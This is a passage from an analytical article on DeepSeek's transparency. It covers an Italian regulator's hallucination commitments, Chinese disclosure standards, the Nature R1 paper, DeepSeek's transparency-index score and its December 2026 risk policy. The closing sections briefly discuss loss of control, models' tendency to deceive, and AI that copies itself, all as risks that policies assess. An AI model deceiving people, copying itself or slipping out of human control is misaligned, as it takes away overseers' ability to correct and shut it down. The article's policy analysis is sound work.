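The technical commitment is harder to assess. The AGCM praised it as an investment in tackling the problem at its root, yet DeepSeek's filing describes much of the work as already done. The company says it "has built" the question-answer pairs, "has optimized" the reward model and "has equipped" the model with live search. It also promised to reduce search, rewriting, legal and behavioral hallucinations, but did not define these four categories. Without a starting rate or a target, almost any improvement would meet the commitment. The fall in V4 Flash's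 rate from 95% to 84% is the kind of change DeepSeek promised, though nothing connects it to the Italian case.

Another regulator, AGCOM, has reserved the right to act on its own. It declined to give the AGCM an opinion because it regards DeepSeek as an AI search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCOM enforces in Italy. The AGCM disagreed and compared DeepSeek's chatbot with Google. It typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google, which returned results about a song by Dalida. When it put much the same question to the chatbot, the chatbot replied that it was well and asked how the user was.

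Reports give different deadlines because the decision sets two. DeepSeek had 90 days from the decision, until 16 March 2026, to carry out the measures, and 120 days from receiving the decision to report to the AGCM. The Next Web gives only the longer period. Failure to comply could bring a fine of €10,000 to €10 million and, if repeated, a suspension of business for up to 30 days.

On 30 April 2026, the AGCM announced the outcome together with similar cases against the French company Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI. By then, the permanent warnings in Italian were in place below the chat windows, according to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). DeepSeek's commitments have no end date, and the AGCM can reopen the case if the company stops honoring them.

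## How outsiders read and scored the disclosure

Few outsiders wrote about the explainer when it appeared, and most who did only summarized it. Chow wrote in the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had "lifted the veil" on how it filters training data. That is half right, since DeepSeek listed what its filters remove but did not describe how they work. Chow also noted that Beijing was tightening its oversight of AI companies, which may better explain why DeepSeek published the document.

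Gizmochina described the explainer as a detailed technical guide, though it contains no formulas and names no datasets. VOI's Indonesian article, *All DeepSeek-Generated Content Is Now Labeled AI-Generated*, relied on Gizmochina, so the two are not independent accounts. Lawyers at Linklaters and reporters at Caixin treated DeepSeek as one of many companies complying with labeling rules, and the lawyers did not mention the explainer.

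Specialists in Chinese AI policy seem to have overlooked the disclosure too, in both Chinese and English. The closest reading came in December 2025 from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what AI developers disclose.

### Did DeepSeek have to publish it?

The Labeling Measures only require providers to explain their labels, but two other Chinese documents call for much of what DeepSeek's explainer contains. The explainer makes the disclosure sound voluntary, as DeepSeek writes that it wants to help people use its models effectively and to ensure their "right to know and control".

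The older document is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Companies that file a generative AI service with the regulator are supposed to assess the service against it and submit the results. The newer one is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, set out in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025, two months after DeepSeek published the explainer.

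Both documents contain nearly the same clause on "service transparency", which requires chatbot providers to give users certain information on the homepage, in the service agreement and in other easy-to-find places. Here are the 2025 standard's requirements, including a separate clause on user input, beside the explainer.

| GB/T 45654-2025, clauses 6.2 and 6.3 | DeepSeek's explainer |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the service | Hallucination; output is no substitute for professional advice |
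| Summary information on models and algorithms | Neural networks, two training steps, token prediction |
| Personal information collected, and its purposes | Possible use of chat input in training; privacy policy for the rest |
| A way to turn off training on user input | A right to opt out; privacy policy for the method |
| People, situations and uses that the service suits | Almost nothing |

Some of the wording also matches. Both Chinese documents divide training into pre-training and "optimization training", the unusual term that DeepSeek uses. The 2025 standard defines data annotation as work done "manually or automatically", and DeepSeek uses the same words to describe how it makes question-answer pairs. A DeepSeek company in Beijing is listed among the organizations that drafted the standard. DeepSeek also named the explainer's web file "model-algorithm-disclosure", which is close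 to the clause's "summary information on the models, algorithms".

The connection is a fairly strong inference, but DeepSeek cites neither document, and nobody appears to have made the connection in print. It also doesn't show that DeepSeek had to publish this particular text. The GB/T standard was not yet in force, and the "T" means it is recommended, whereas the standard for labels is mandatory. TC260's document had been out for 18 months, and DeepSeek's chatbot had been running for almost eight months. Either DeepSeek was late, or it had already tried to satisfy the clause elsewhere, for instance with the warnings in its terms of use.

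China's binding 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which also covers generative systems, requires providers to publish the basic principles, purpose and main workings of their algorithms. Providers can choose the form of publication.

DeepSeek therefore probably had to disclose much of this somewhere. It chose to write a separate document in plain language, translate it into English, and add an account of its data filters and its open-source policy. The same rules cover other public chatbots in China, so DeepSeek's competitors should have published comparable statements. Press reports compared the companies' labels but not their explanations of training, so it is hard to tell how unusual DeepSeek's explanation was.

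### What experts already had, and the *Nature* paper

Technical readers had better sources than the explainer. In early 2025, DeepSeek released a series of software projects with details of how it optimizes its models, according to Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Open-Sources AI Model Training Details*. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), a survey that had appeared by March, covers the mixture-of-experts design, the way DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and so doesn't need a second model to estimate how good each one is. DeepSeek mentions none of these in the explainer. Months before the explainer appeared, Stoyanovich told the House committee that DeepSeek's releases were encouraging greater openness in the American industry.

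On 17 September 2025, sixteen days after the explainer, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, which got far more attention than the explainer had. Xinhua, China's state news agency, called the paper a step toward greater transparency in *China's open-source model DeepSeek unveils AI black box, promotes transparency* (2025). Scientific American reported that R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review.

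Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, called it "a very welcome precedent". Tunstall argued that if companies don't share much of their process publicly, outsiders can hardly judge whether the systems are risky. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said other firms should do the same.

In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek also toned down language that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including what kinds of data it had used and how safe the model was. It told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Sun found this "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall could not be completely sure, but said that other labs' attempts to replicate the work suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without such examples. The denial is therefore plausible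 but unproven, and DeepSeek did not release the training data that could settle the matter. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* was less favorable, and its headline said that the look inside "doesn't provide all the answers".

DeepSeek also reported in the paper's supplement that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of the cost of the base model. It reported using about 147,000 hours of chip time, which comes to $294,000 at $2 an hour. Like the figure for V3, this covers only chip rental.

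### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their flagship models. Each question has a written standard and is worth one point. Of the 100, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. This was the third edition of the index and the first to include Chinese companies.

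The index team asked the companies to submit reports on their own practices. For DeepSeek and five others, it gathered the information itself, using AI agents to search and people to check the results. The index team, not DeepSeek, therefore produced the "DeepSeek Transparency Report".

DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100, below the average of about 41, and came eighth. IBM led with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14 each. DeepSeek earned 11 points for what went into R1, 14 for the model and its release, and 7 for its use and effects.

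The scorers used the explainer as evidence on six questions. The right-hand column summarizes the index's examples of a good answer, which Stanford CRFM published.

| Question | DeepSeek's score | Example of a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| How the company acquires data | 0 | Web crawling, licensing and model-generated data; no new human-written data and no data from the company's products |
| How it processes data | 1 | Six steps, including removing duplicates and splitting text into tokens |
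| Why it processes data | 1 | To remove toxic, private or low-quality material |
| Which techniques it uses | 0 | A specific tool for each step, such as a text classifier trained on Wikipedia |
| Which risks it considered | 1 | Misinformation, harassment, cybersecurity, bioweapons, leaks of personal data |
| How long it keeps data and how deletion works | 0 | Chat logs deleted after 90 days; deleted data left out of later retraining |

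The scorers based the two points for data processing only on the explainer. For the point on risks, they also cited the R1 paper and DeepSeek's terms, so the explainer contributed two or three of DeepSeek's 32 points. The *Nature* paper contributed to at least four, including those for the amount of training data and the sources of synthetic data.

DeepSeek writes that it filters out credit card numbers and pornography. It would have earned another point, for techniques, if it had also explained how. For example, it could have said that it finds the card numbers with a pattern-matching rule and the pornography with a classifier trained on a named set of pages. This detail would also help outsiders judge the filtering, because a classifier trained mostly on English pages may miss a lot in other languages.

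DeepSeek scored zero for data acquisition but came close to earning the point. The index lists six methods: existing public datasets, crawling, data from the company's own products, licensing, human work and generation by models. Its example of a full answer is only two sentences long. The scorers withheld the point because the origins of the e-books and of R1's later training data were unclear. They quoted the explainer's passage on pre-training, but not the one on optimization training, where DeepSeek mentions user input, pairs made by its researchers and pairs made automatically. That passage covers three of the six methods, although it concerns DeepSeek's models in general, not R1 specifically.

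### How far to trust the score

The scoring was sometimes generous. DeepSeek received a point for disclosing all its processing methods, although the list in its explainer omits removing duplicates and splitting text into tokens, which every model of this kind needs. It received another for having a product roadmap because it had told users to look forward to "multimodal support and other cutting-edge features". Releasing the weights of a 671-billion-parameter model also earns one point, even though the weights let outsiders run their own tests, which no written disclosure can replace.

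In other places the scorers were strict. DeepSeek got nothing for the amount of computation because it reported chip hours and not the number of arithmetic operations. The scorers acknowledged that an outsider could estimate it. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for each token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This covers V3's pre-training, which took most of the chip time. The zero means that DeepSeek did not state the number, but the public still has a fair idea of it.

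The index also measures disclosure, not good conduct. A company can earn a point by stating that it has no bug bounty, a program that pays people for reporting flaws. A company that discloses nothing doesn't get the point, even if its practice is better. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition, discusses shortcomings in its choice of companies, questions and scoring.

The most serious objection is that DeepSeek's 32 points partly reflect how little it took part in the scoring. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher. In the 2024 edition, participating companies released new information on an average of 16.6 questions. The questions have changed, so the figure doesn't carry over exactly, but it suggests that DeepSeek could have gained much more by answering the team than it did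 from the explainer.

There is also a small possible conflict of interest, because Klyman, a lead author, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finalized the scores by then, and another author reviewed Klyman's contributions.

On safety testing, DeepSeek still scored zero for publishing risk evaluations, naming outside evaluators and showing that its safety training works. To earn credit for risk evaluations, it would have had to publish figures, such as how often attackers got the model to produce each kind of harmful material. It also scored zero for risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a company delays or cancels a release.

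### The risk policy of December 2026

DeepSeek addressed thresholds more than a year later. By April 2026, it had a web page, *Transparency*, listing its models with their technical reports and model cards (short documents describing each model). On 3 December 2026, it added a summary of its policy on systemic risks (dangers from advanced models that could affect all of society).

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. DeepSeek tests what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the safeguards work, iFeng reports. It assesses the release of open weights separately from access through its website or programming interface.

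For open weights, DeepSeek places a model in one of three tiers in each risk area:

| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Additional analysis against DeepSeek's "red lines", safeguards, committee approval |
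| L3 | At or above the leading models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

If the strongest open-weight model completes 40% of the tasks in a hacking test and the strongest closed model completes 70%, a DeepSeek model that completes 50% is in L2. If another company then releases an open-weight model that completes 55%, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, although its hacking ability has not changed. This makes some sense, because attackers could already download the stronger model. But if every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify. The extra red-line analysis begins only at L2, so it might not catch this gradual escalation.

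The explainer covered none of the four areas in any depth. The misuse risks it lists resemble those in the annex to TC260's 2024 document, which covers prohibited content, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights. In the same document, TC260 also told providers to watch for AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for AI being used to write malware or create biological and chemical weapons. DeepSeek could have discussed these dangers in its 2025 explainer but left them out.

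The policy also departs from the explainer's claim that technology is neutral. According to Yicai's longer report in Chinese, DeepSeek now distinguishes between a model's ability to deceive and its tendency to do so. Such a tendency would belong to the model itself, whatever its user wants.

DeepSeek is also more cautious about open weights in the policy. In the explainer, it presented them as a public benefit and mentioned no dangers. It still defends them as good for research, transparency and society's defenses, but now acknowledges that it has less control once people download a model, and that the safeguards on its own service do not come with the weights. It therefore says it will test all models intended for open release without those safeguards.

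An ethics committee oversees the policy and must approve the release of weights in L2 and L3. It has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and from teams such as security, law and product development. Outside experts can attend by invitation. Yicai's reporter doubted whether companies would keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

The policy might now earn DeepSeek the index's point for risk thresholds, if the published summary is specific enough about the red lines. It would not earn the point for risk evaluation, which requires test results. Outsiders would also struggle to check a decision to release an L3 model, because DeepSeek only has to document the safety margin internally.
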